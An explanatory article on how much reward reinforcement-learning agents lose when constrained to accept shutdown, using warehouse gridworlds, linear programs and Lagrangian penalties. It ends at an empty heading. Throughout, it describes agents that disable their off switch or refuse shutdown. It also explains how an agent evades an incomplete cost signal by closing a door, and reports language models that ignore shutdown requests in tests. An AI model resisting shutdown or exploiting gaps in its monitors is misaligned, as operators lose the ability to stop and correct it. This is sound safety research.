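# The performance cost of corrigibility constraints in reinforcement learning

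## What the performance cost of corrigibility means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept interruption, correction and shutdown by its operators, without acting to prevent or provoke them. An agent switched off halfway through a task earns no more reward from it, so training for reward alone can favour behaviour that keeps the agent running. An agent constrained to be corrigible has to give up that behaviour, and the reward it loses by doing so is the performance cost of corrigibility.

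Published estimates of the performance cost of corrigibility differ widely. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, presents a way of making agents accept shutdown and new goals "at no cost to performance". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that some technical solutions carry a high safety tax, meaning a loss of general performance in exchange for safety. The estimates differ partly because the two papers examine different methods. The papers also count different things as performance.

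### An agent, a target and a button

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test environment for learning agents that contains most of what the definitions require. An agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a target, passing through a narrow corridor where operators often need to stop it so that it does not run into other workers. One tile in the corridor represents these interruptions by triggering a shutdown with a fixed probability when the agent enters it. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the shutdown mechanism, but the agent has to take a detour to reach it. In Hudson's version, the tile issues a shutdown request, which the agent may also be able to refuse.

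Researchers describe such a world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states (where the agent stands, whether it has pressed the button, whether a request has arrived), actions (a step in one of four directions), transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and rewards. Here the agent receives a large reward at the target and loses a little at every step. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy π is the total reward that it can expect to collect:

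V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value, so a detour that delays the reward lowers the return even before counting any penalty for the extra steps.

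If the agent cannot refuse a shutdown, the policy with the highest return depends on how long the detour to the button is and how likely a shutdown is. When the detour is short and a shutdown is likely, that policy first presses the button to disable the shutdown. The operators would prefer an agent that walks straight to the target and stops if told to. The performance cost in this world is the difference in return between these two policies.

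### Which desiderata can become constraints

The usual list of what a corrigible agent should do comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They imagine programmers who have written down a first attempt at their goal, as a utility function that they do not fully trust. The programmers want to combine it with a second function that rewards shutting down. The combined function should meet five desiderata:

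1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button, or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the programmers' original utility function.

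The first desideratum translates directly into a constraint on behaviour. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it obedience and write it as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that if we set the human's instruction H to "shut down", the system shuts down with certainty. The "do" extends the constraint to requests the human would never ordinarily send. Without it, an agent might obey only the requests it normally receives. Carey and Everitt count the system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too, so the constraint also covers much of the fourth desideratum.

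Desiderata 2 and 3 are harder because they concern incentives. Two agents might both walk past the button, one because its goal gives it nothing to gain from pressing it, and the other because the detour is slightly too long. They behave identically until somebody moves the button closer. One can instead write down a behavioural substitute, such as "never press the button" or "never hang around on the request tile". Observers can test these rules without access to the agent's internals, an advantage that Carey and Everitt claim for behavioural definitions generally.

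A substitute has to specify what it forbids, which is difficult. As Hudson notes, penalising both refusal and the button would work in the warehouse, but in a more complex setting nobody can list every way an agent could block a request. A ban on anything that lowers the chance of a shutdown would forbid too much. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. Carey and Everitt instead require the agent to keep the human "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, as far as the human can tell, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. This excludes deception aimed at avoiding shutdown but still permits other manipulation, provided the agent does enough good alongside it.

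The performance cost arises in the fifth desideratum, the objective that the agent pursues within whatever constraints the others impose. Soares and colleagues asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, but left the question open. They were not satisfied with the answer "at all costs", since an agent under that instruction might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

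### Three ways of building corrigibility in

The mildest option is to give the agent a budget for interfering with shutdown. The designer adds a second signal to the MDP, the cost, which equals 1 whenever the agent interferes and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its return subject to a limit on the expected total cost, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this formulation as one of the most popular in the field. It is popular partly because the cost adds up over time just as the reward does, so the same mathematical tools handle both. But the limit applies only to the average, so a budget of 0.1 allows an agent to disable its off switch in one episode out of ten, and few operators would call that agent corrigible. Only a budget of zero rules this out. Since the cost is never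 negative, a policy can then meet the budget only by never interfering.

A stricter option is a rule that must hold in every state the agent reaches, with probability 1. Such a rule also excludes some actions that don't break it directly. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) finds the permitted actions by working backwards from the last step. An action is safe if it respects the limit and every state it might lead to still offers a safe action. Suppose the warehouse had a one-way passage whose only exit ran over the button. Entering the passage breaks no rule, but it commits the agent to breaking one later, so the calculation rules out the passage as well, even if it is a shortcut.

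Designers can also express a rule through the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the standard method, in which any violation brings a heavy penalty and sends the agent to a failure state it can never leave. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks deference to the human first, then keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact, and finally the task. The weights differ so much that task reward, which Nayebi assumes is bounded, can never outweigh a safety term.

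The remaining option is to change the goal so that the agent has nothing to gain from interfering. Soares and colleagues argue for this over restraining the agent. They point out that an agent penalized for deception still benefits from finding a way to mislead its programmers that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for such loopholes, even if the search is likely to fail.

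It is difficult to change a goal without side effects, though. In Hudson's version of the warehouse, a penalty for refusing requests makes the agent take the detour to the button, while a reward for accepting them makes it loop back over the request tile until a request arrives. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent will give up reward to prevent the button press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if that reward is too high.

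Their candidate for the middle is utility indifference. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) surveys the family of methods it belongs to. On shutdown, the agent receives compensation set so that it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Until the button is pressed, it therefore acts exactly like an agent that has the original goal and believes the button will never be pressed. In the warehouse, it walks straight to the target. Because the agent is indifferent to the button, it also won't accept even a slight inconvenience to keep its subagents obedient, so the method fails the fourth desideratum.

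### The cost as a formula

For a budget or a rule, the designer has a set of permitted policies, and the definition follows at once:

performance cost = (highest V(π) among all policies) − (highest V(π) among corrigible policies)

Some papers call the performance cost the optimality gap. The gap can't be negative, because the corrigible policies are a subset of all policies. It is zero when at least one of the best policies is corrigible. Tightening the constraint can only raise the gap or leave it unchanged. The gap is measured in units of reward, so comparing it between two tasks requires a common scale.

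Changing an agent's goal produces a policy directly, without specifying which policies are permitted. One can still score that policy by the original reward and measure how far it falls short of the best available policy. If the policy meets the corrigibility constraint, this shortfall is at least as large as the performance cost. A policy that violates the constraint may have a smaller shortfall because it is less corrigible.

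The first term of the formula also depends on what the agent is able to do, because that determines what "all policies" includes. If the agent can refuse a request without penalty, the best unconstrained policy is to walk straight to the target and refuse. If it can't, the best policy may be to press the button, which takes longer. The same corrigible behaviour therefore has a higher performance cost when it is compared with an agent that is free to refuse.

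Three other quantities appear in the same literature, sometimes under similar names. The duality gap is the difference between the value of the constrained problem and the best bound obtainable from its penalised version. This gap can be zero even when the performance cost is large, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting where it is zero. Regret, or the cost of learning, is the reward an agent misses while finding the best constrained policy. It is measured against that policy, whose reward already reflects the performance cost. Constraint violation measures how far the agent oversteps the limit during learning. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) tracks a strong form of it, in which a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one.

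### Which reward, and which episodes

So far V has stood for the reward the agent trains on, which is usually a proxy for what the designers want. Leike and colleagues give each of their test worlds both a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that captures the designers' goal. Carey and Everitt measure outcomes entirely in the human's utility.

The sign of the performance cost can depend on whether it is measured in proxy reward or true reward. The cost in proxy reward cannot be negative, since the unconstrained agent has found the policy with the most proxy reward. But that agent never maximised the true reward, so a constraint that lets operators halt a mistaken plan may leave them better off. This possibility is central to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models an agent that treats its own estimate of utility as uncertain.

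The measured cost also depends on whether episodes that end in shutdown count. Leike and colleagues score their warehouse agent only on episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher than the longer detour to disable the off switch. If every episode counted, the agent that disables its off switch could score higher. Leike and colleagues call their measure an imperfect approximation, which breaks down if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

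Hudson's guarantee has a similar limit. The theorem compares returns only up to the first request for an update, so it leaves out what the agent forgoes by complying. Hudson notes that a corrigible agent may even do better before that request, since it uses no resources to prevent requests.

Thorstad's complaint about a high safety tax concerns a usefulness score that adjusts for episode length. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button postpones the end of the episode, and rewarded them for being neutral about how long the episode lasts. They measured usefulness by dividing the coins an agent collects by the most that any policy could expect to collect in the same number of steps. Thorstad describes a grid where an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An agent that always presses it and an agent that randomises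 between the two lengths both earn a perfect score, but the first collects more coins on average. Placing more coins within reach of the longer route can make this difference arbitrarily large.

Measuring reward only up to the first shutdown request, or adjusting it for running time, leaves out part of the possible performance cost relevant to an operator deciding whether to deploy an agent. Counting all the lost proxy reward can overstate that cost, because it treats every shutdown as a loss, including those that prevented an accident.

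## Calculating the cost when the environment is known

A designer who knows every reward and transition probability in an environment can calculate the performance cost without training an agent. The calculation searches over how often the agent visits each state and what it does there, rather than over policies. This makes finding the best corrigible policy a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software routinely solves such problems.

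A simplified version of the warehouse uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Reaching the target gives a reward of 10. On the direct route, a shutdown request arrives with probability 0.5, the agent cannot refuse it, and a stopped agent earns nothing. The agent can instead take a detour to a button that disables requests. The detour reduces its reward by 1 and guarantees that it reaches the target. Rewards are not discounted. The original environment from Leike and colleagues also has a 50 percent chance of interruption, but its target is worth 50, each step subtracts 1, and an interrupted agent keeps losing 1 per step until the episode ends.

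In the simplified version, the direct route returns 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and the detour returns 10 − 1 = 9. Comparing two routes doesn't require a linear program, but the same steps work in environments with thousands of states, where there are too many policies to list one by one.

### From policies to occupancy measures

Searching over policies directly is awkward because the return multiplies their probabilities together. Suppose an agent has to turn left at two junctions in a row to reach a target. If it always turns left, it always arrives, and if it never turns left, it never arrives. A policy halfway between these two turns left half the time at each junction, but it arrives only a quarter of the time. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, note that constrained MDPs therefore lack the convex shape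 that makes an optimisation problem easy. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.)

The occupancy measure avoids the problem by recording how often the agent ends up in each situation. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define it for episodes of fixed length without discounting, which suits the button example:

qₕ(s, a) = P(the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a)

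The usual discounted definition adds up these probabilities over all steps, with less weight on later steps, and multiplies each total by 1 − γ so that the results sum to 1.

The expected reward at any step is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Adding up the steps gives the return, and the same sum with the cost signal c in place of the reward r gives the expected total cost:

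return = Σ qₕ(s, a) r(s, a)

total cost = Σ qₕ(s, a) c(s, a)

Both sums run over every step, state and action. The rewards and costs are fixed numbers that the designer knows, so both expressions are linear in q.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, since an agent can only be in a state if it started there or came from somewhere else. This gives one equation for each state s and each step after the first:

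Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) qₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

The left side is the probability of being in s at step h. The right side adds up the probabilities of every way of getting there, over all previous states s′ and actions a′. These equations are called flow constraints because probability moves between states like water through a network of pipes, where whatever leaves a junction must first have entered it. The probabilities at the first step must match the starting distribution, and no entry can be negative.

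Any table that satisfies these conditions belongs to some policy, which the designer can read back by division:

πₕ(a | s) = qₕ(s, a) / Σ_b qₕ(s, b)

The probability of an action in a state is the share of visits to that state on which the agent takes the action. If the agent never visits the state, the action probabilities there can be set arbitrarily.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that, in the discounted case, an agent with a memory can do no better than these policies, which depend only on the current state and step. Any policy, including one whose choices depend on everything that has happened so far, has an occupancy measure, and the division above turns that measure into a memoryless policy. The occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same flow equations, which have only one solution for a given set of action probabilities. The two policies therefore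 have the same occupancy measure, and so the same return and cost.

### The linear program and the button example

The designer can now state the whole problem as a linear program:

maximise Σ qₕ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ qₕ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the flow constraints, and qₕ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here d is the budget for interference. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi et al., 2021) credits the equivalence between constrained MDPs and linear programs to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. To get the performance cost, the designer solves the linear program without the budget, then with it, and subtracts the second return from the first.

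Without the budget, the designer could also use the simpler method of working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. Efroni and colleagues point out that this can fail under a constraint. The best action in one state may then depend on how much of the budget the policy uses in other states, so the designer has to solve for all of them together.

In the button example, let x be the probability that the agent takes the detour and presses the button. It takes the direct route with probability 1 − x. Half of that probability flows to the target and the other half to shutdown, while everything on the detour flows to the target. The agent therefore reaches the target with probability 0.5(1 − x) + x, or 0.5 + 0.5x. Its return is

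10(0.5 + 0.5x) − x = 5 + 4x

The cost signal is 1 when the agent presses the button, so the expected total cost is x, and the budget requires x ≤ d. Since the return rises with x, the best policy presses the button with probability d, the most the budget allows, and its expected return is 5 + 4d.

| Highest permitted probability of pressing the button (d) | Best return | Performance cost | Share of the unconstrained return |
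|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

Full corrigibility means a budget of zero, so it lowers the return by 4, or 44 percent of the unconstrained return. The percentage depends on where the reward scale starts, so it is less informative than it looks. If the agent also earned 10 in every episode regardless of what it did, full corrigibility would still lower the return by 4, but this would be only 21 percent of the new maximum of 19.

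### Why the best policy may randomise

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, but with a budget, the best policy can require choosing actions at random. In the button example with d = 0.99, the only deterministic policy that meets the constraint is never to press the button, which returns 5. A policy that presses it with probability 0.99 also meets the constraint and returns 8.96 on average.

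*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best amount of randomising also depends on where the agent starts. Only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 in the main reward but −1 in a second signal, whose expected total must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 in both. If the agent starts on the left 80 percent of the time, it can move right on at most a quarter of those occasions. If it starts there 60 percent of the time, it can move right on up to two thirds of them. A designer who changes the mix of starting states therefore has to recalculate both the policy and the performance lost to the constraint, whereas in an ordinary MDP a single policy is best from every starting state.

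*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much the agent randomises over any run. With a single budget, the agent only needs to toss one weighted coin at the start of the episode to choose between two deterministic policies. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* presents a linear program for finding the best such mixture.

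Designers may still dislike randomising because it makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain or reproduce, but banning it can make the calculation much harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that even checking whether some deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method handles every large case in a reasonable time. The proof sets constraints that a deterministic agent can satisfy only by returning to its starting state after exactly N steps, where N is the number of states. To do this, the agent must visit every state once, and finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

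Full corrigibility, a budget of zero, avoids the difficulty because the designer can delete every action that counts as interference or might force the agent to interfere later. This leaves an ordinary MDP with a deterministic best policy, which in the warehouse is to always take the direct route.

### How the best return changes with the budget

In the button example, the graph of the best return against the budget is a straight line from 5 at d = 0 to 9 at d = 1. In general, the graph is concave, so it never gets steeper as the budget grows. Paternain and colleagues prove this using occupancy measures. An equal mixture of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets also satisfies the flow constraints, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, this policy's return is the average of the two returns, and its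 cost is at most the average of the two budgets. The best policy for the average budget must do at least as well, so the graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

A small change to the warehouse example puts a bend in the graph of return against budget. Suppose half of all days are busy, with the usual 0.5 chance of a shutdown request, and half are quiet, with a 0.2 chance. The agent knows which kind of day it is. Disabling requests gains 4 on a busy day but only 1 on a quiet day, when the direct route already returns 8. An agent that never presses the button averages 6.5. An agent with a small budget should spend all of it on busy days, so the return rises by 4 per unit of budget until it reaches 8.5 at d = 0.5. After that, the agent can only add presses on quiet days, and the return rises by 1 per unit until it reaches 9.

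Full corrigibility reduces the agent's return by 2.5 in this version, and 2 of that loss occurs when the budget falls from 0.5 to zero. Because return is concave in the budget, each further cut reduces return by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. An experiment that reduces interference from frequent to occasional may therefore underestimate how much return the agent would lose by eliminating the rest.

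### The multiplier as a price

The slope of the graph is the Lagrange multiplier, the return gained per unit of extra budget. In the button example it is 4, so raising the permitted probability of pressing the button by 0.01 raises the best return by 0.04. The multiplier is zero when the constraint makes no difference. If disabling requests reduced the return by 6, for instance, the detour would yield only 4 and the agent would take the direct route even without the constraint.

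A designer can read the multiplier as the reward gained per unit of relaxation and compare it with the harm that the constraint prevents. Suppose the operators judge that running the agent with a disabled off switch does as much damage as losing 20 units of reward. They should then refuse to relax the constraint for a gain of 4. Both numbers must be on the same scale, and the operators have to estimate the harm separately. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier. A designer who sets separate budgets for pressing the button and for delaying a shutdown can see which of them restricts the return more, and look there first for a way to meet the same goal with less loss of reward.

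The multiplier is the slope of the graph at a single budget, so it can mislead when the change in budget is large. On the graph with busy and quiet days, it is 4 at a budget of zero. Multiplying this by a full unit of budget gives an estimate of 4 for the gain from complete freedom to press the button, but the actual gain is 2.5. Because the graph is concave, an estimate made this way is always an upper limit on the gain from a larger budget.

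Designers can also limit the multiplier without solving the whole program. They need the Slater constant, the margin by which the safest available policy satisfies the constraint. In the button example the safest policy never presses, which leaves the whole budget unspent, so the Slater constant is d. Ding and colleagues prove that

multiplier ≤ (best return within the budget − return of a safe policy) / (margin of that safe policy)

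This follows because the graph is concave, so its slope at any point is no steeper than the average slope leading up to it, and the right-hand side is at least as large as that average. For the button, the formula gives (5 + 4d − 5) / d = 4, which equals the true slope because the graph is straight. On the graph with busy and quiet days, a budget of 0.75 gives an upper limit of 3, while the true slope is 1.

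The formula requires the best return, which is usually what the designer is trying to find. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) gives a cruder limit that can be calculated without it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most 1 / (ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the Slater constant. A designer can find ζ by ignoring the task and solving an ordinary MDP for the safest policy. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, the limit is 100.

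Both limits fail for full corrigibility. At a budget of zero, even the safest policy only just meets the constraint, so the Slater constant is zero and the formulas divide by it. In a finite environment, the graph has a limited number of straight pieces, so the performance gained per unit of budget is still finite at zero, such as the 4 in the button example, but the designer has to solve the program to find it. To use the limits instead, the designer would have to allow some interference, such as a disabled off switch in one episode out of a hundred.

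### What the calculation needs

The linear program requires the transition probabilities, which Bai and colleagues say are not available in realistic environments. Errors in these probabilities cause errors in the calculated cost. If the designer of the simple warehouse estimated the chance of a shutdown request as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the calculated cost of full corrigibility would be 3 instead of 4.

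A tight constraint magnifies such errors. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) shows that a small error in estimating a policy's constraint value can make the best policy appear to break the constraint. If a designer then rejects that policy, an error of ε can, in the paper's analysis, reduce the return by as much as ε / (ζ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 could reduce the return by 1, on a scale where the maximum is 10.

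The program can also be too large to solve. It has one unknown for each combination of state, action and step. Leike and colleagues use grids of up to 100 cells, with four actions and up to 100 steps. Keeping track of whether the agent has pressed the button doubles the number of states, which gives up to about 80,000 unknowns. That is manageable, but each further yes-or-no fact in the state doubles the number again, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. For a language model working through a long conversation, the state would include all the text so far, and there would be too many possible states to list.

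Even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, the designer needs a cost signal that detects every form of interference. Suppose the agent in the warehouse could also block requests by closing a door, which would reduce its return by 2, and the signal covered only the button. With a budget of zero, the agent would close the door every time and earn a return of 8. The designer would conclude that full corrigibility lowers the return by 1, when it really lowers it by 4, and would deploy an agent that avoids shutdown in every episode. According to Leike and colleagues, finding safety measures that work beyond a single environment is mostly an open research question.

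Tests on current language models show how easily a simple cost signal can miss non-compliance with shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The models could formally stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it, and they could check whether the request carried the operator's signature. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, two benchmarks of software tasks. Formal postponements and refusals made up only 17 percent of these failures on the first benchmark and 29 percent on the second. In most of the others, the model just issued another command for its task. A cost signal that counted only formal postponements and refusals would have missed more than two thirds of the failures on either benchmark.

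Penalising every response other than stopping would cause the opposite problem, because some requests are fake. In a separate test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. The correct response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped. A signal that penalised ignoring any request would have penalised Qwen for behaving correctly. In a linear program, it would also rule out policies that the operators want to permit, which could make corrigibility appear to reduce performance more than it does.

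## When a penalty can replace the constraint

Designers who lack the model that the linear program needs can drop the budget and instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent interferes with shutdown. This leaves an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can handle. In most settings, some penalty gives the correct value for the best return within the budget, but it may not produce the correct policy.

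To find the right penalty, the designer writes down a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

Here C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, d is the budget, and λ is the penalty per unit of cost, which cannot be negative. A policy loses λ for each unit by which it exceeds the budget and gains λ for each unit it leaves unspent. The best score that any policy can reach at a given penalty is

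D(λ) = max L(π, λ) over all policies π

For any given penalty, the highest score is at least the best return within the budget, because every policy that meets the budget scores at least its own return. Each penalty therefore gives an upper bound on the return of any policy that meets the budget. The dual problem is to find the penalty that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return within the budget.

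### The dual of the button example

In the button example, an agent that presses the button with probability x earns 5 + 4x at a cost of x. Its Lagrangian is

L = 5 + 4x − λ(x − d) = 5 + λd + (4 − λ)x

If λ is below 4, the agent does best by always pressing, which gives D(λ) = 9 − λ(1 − d). If λ is above 4, it does best by never pressing, which gives D(λ) = 5 + λd. As λ rises, the first expression falls and the second grows, so the bound is lowest where they meet, at λ = 4. With a budget of d = 0.1, penalties of 3, 4 and 5 give bounds of 6.3, 5.4 and 5.5.

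At λ = 4 the bound is 5 + 4d, which equals the best return from the linear program. The duality gap is therefore zero for every budget d, but the corrigibility constraint still lowers the best return from 9 to 5 + 4d. The loss is 4(1 − d), or 3.6 when the budget is 0.1.

### Why the gap is usually zero

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero in any constrained MDP where rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, and the dual of a non-concave problem generally gives only an upper bound.

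The graph of the best return against the budget shows why the theorem holds. Each penalty λ corresponds to a straight line of slope λ that rests on top of the graph, and the height of this line at budget d is D(λ). Solving the dual problem means finding the line that is lowest at d. If the graph is concave, some line touches it at d, so the minimum of D(λ) equals the best return. The proof gets this concavity from mixing occupancy measures. Slater's condition keeps d away from the edge of the graph, where the graph can be so steep that no line of finite slope touches it.

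If the graph has a dip, the lowest line passes over it and leaves a gap. This happens in the button example if the designer allows only deterministic policies. The best return is then 5 for every budget below 1 and jumps to 9 at a budget of 1. At d = 0.1 the constrained value is 5, but the lowest line runs from 5 to 9 and gives a dual value of 5.4, so the gap is 0.4. At d = 0.99 the gap is 3.96. A designer who read the dual value as an achievable return would overestimate the return and underestimate the performance cost, both by the size of the gap.

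Paternain and colleagues also tested their result on a grid that resembles the warehouse. An agent could reach its goal by crossing an unsafe bridge or by taking a longer route over a safe one, and the constraint required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When the researchers found the exact best policy for each penalty, the duality gap practically vanished. The agent still lost reward because it had to take the longer route.

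### Policies represented by neural networks

The theorem assumes that the agent can choose any policy, whereas in practice a neural network with a limited number of parameters represents the policy. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues show that the two occupancy measures then differ by at most ε / (1 − γ), so small errors do not build up without limit over a long run. For a single constraint, the dual value that the network reaches lies between the true constrained optimum and

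optimum − (B₀ + λ_ε B₁) ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ and B₁ are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly smaller budget. The proof uses a smaller budget because a network that approximates a policy may exceed a budget that the policy just meets. If B₀ and B₁ are both 1, λ_ε is 4, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.05 on a scale where the highest return is 10.

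Many networks do not meet the assumption. Paternain and colleagues note that a network often outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that chooses at random between two very different actions, which the best policy under a budget may need to do. In their grid experiment, the gap widened when they made the agent treat larger blocks of cells as a single state, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

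### Why a fixed penalty can pick the wrong policy

Even when the gap is exactly zero, training an agent at the optimal penalty may not produce the optimal policy. With a budget of 0.1, the optimal policy in the button example presses the button in one episode out of ten. But the agent always presses it if the penalty is below 4 and never presses it if the penalty is above 4. At exactly 4, every policy scores 5.4, so training does not favor the optimal one. Estimating the penalty at 3.99, only 0.01 too low, produces an agent that disables its off switch in every episode.

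A fixed penalty can replace the constraint at the corners of the graph. In the version with busy and quiet days, the agent gains 4 by pressing on a busy day and 1 by pressing on a quiet day. Any penalty between 1 and 4 makes it press on busy days only, which is the best policy for a budget of 0.5. But the best policy for a budget of 0.3 is to press on only some busy days, and no fixed penalty makes that the only optimal policy.

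Combining several signals into one weighted reward is called scalarisation. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) calls the mistake of expecting a fixed weight to solve the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, so knowing how the opponent plays doesn't tell you what to do. But playing at random is the only strategy the opponent couldn't exploit by changing tactics.

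A common response is to adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates this with one state and two actions, and finds that only the slower-changing quantity converges. Most published methods of this type change the penalty slowly and the policy quickly, so the policy keeps swinging between its two extremes. Reversing the speeds made the policy converge in the simulation, though slowly and with oscillations.

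### Adjusting the penalty while the agent runs

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make use of the swings in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Training on a fixed weighted combination of rewards can't teach the agent to divide its time this way, whatever the weights. Depending on the weights, the agent either stays in one region, spends half its time in the middle, or gets the same reward from every policy.

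Their solution, state augmentation, makes the multiplier part of what the agent observes. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every value of the multiplier. Once it is deployed, a simple rule updates the multiplier after each block of steps:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost in the block − d))

The multiplier tracks how far the agent has overspent, and the step size η sets how strongly it reacts. The agent switches policies as the multiplier rises and falls. If some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, the long-run average cost stays within the budget with probability 1. The average return is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between the cost in one step and the budget. In a test with four regions, the agent met every time requirement in all 100 runs.

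In the button example, with d = 0.1, η = 1 and each episode as one block, the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.9 with each press. The agent presses in the first five episodes, which takes the multiplier to 4.5. Each episode without a press then lowers it by 0.1, and after that the agent presses about once in ten episodes. By the guarantee, the average return is within about 0.4 of the optimum. Cutting η to 0.1 tightens this bound to 0.04, but the agent then presses in each of the first 45 episodes. Starting with a high multiplier would avoid this, since the agent would not press the button at first.

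A designer could also save the policies from training and pick one at random for each episode. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks. Averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their behaviour, so the designer would have to store them all.

### How language-model training avoids ties

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a second penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under mild conditions, this second penalty leaves only one best policy at the optimal multiplier, so a penalty fixed at that multiplier recovers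 the constrained policy.

Suppose the agent in the button example starts from a model that presses half the time, and the KL term has weight 1. At a penalty of λ, its best probability of pressing is

x = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − 4))

The agent's rate of pressing changes smoothly with the penalty, without a jump at 4. A penalty of about 6.2 makes the agent press in 10 percent of episodes, and lowering the penalty to 6.1 raises the rate only to 10.9 percent. To get this result, the designer has changed the objective so that the agent also tries to stay close to the original model.

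Huang and colleagues use the same property to save computation. They calculate the optimal multiplier from a stored set of scored responses, in one case 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and then train the model once. Earlier methods had to update the model again each time the multiplier changed.

### When the environment is uncertain

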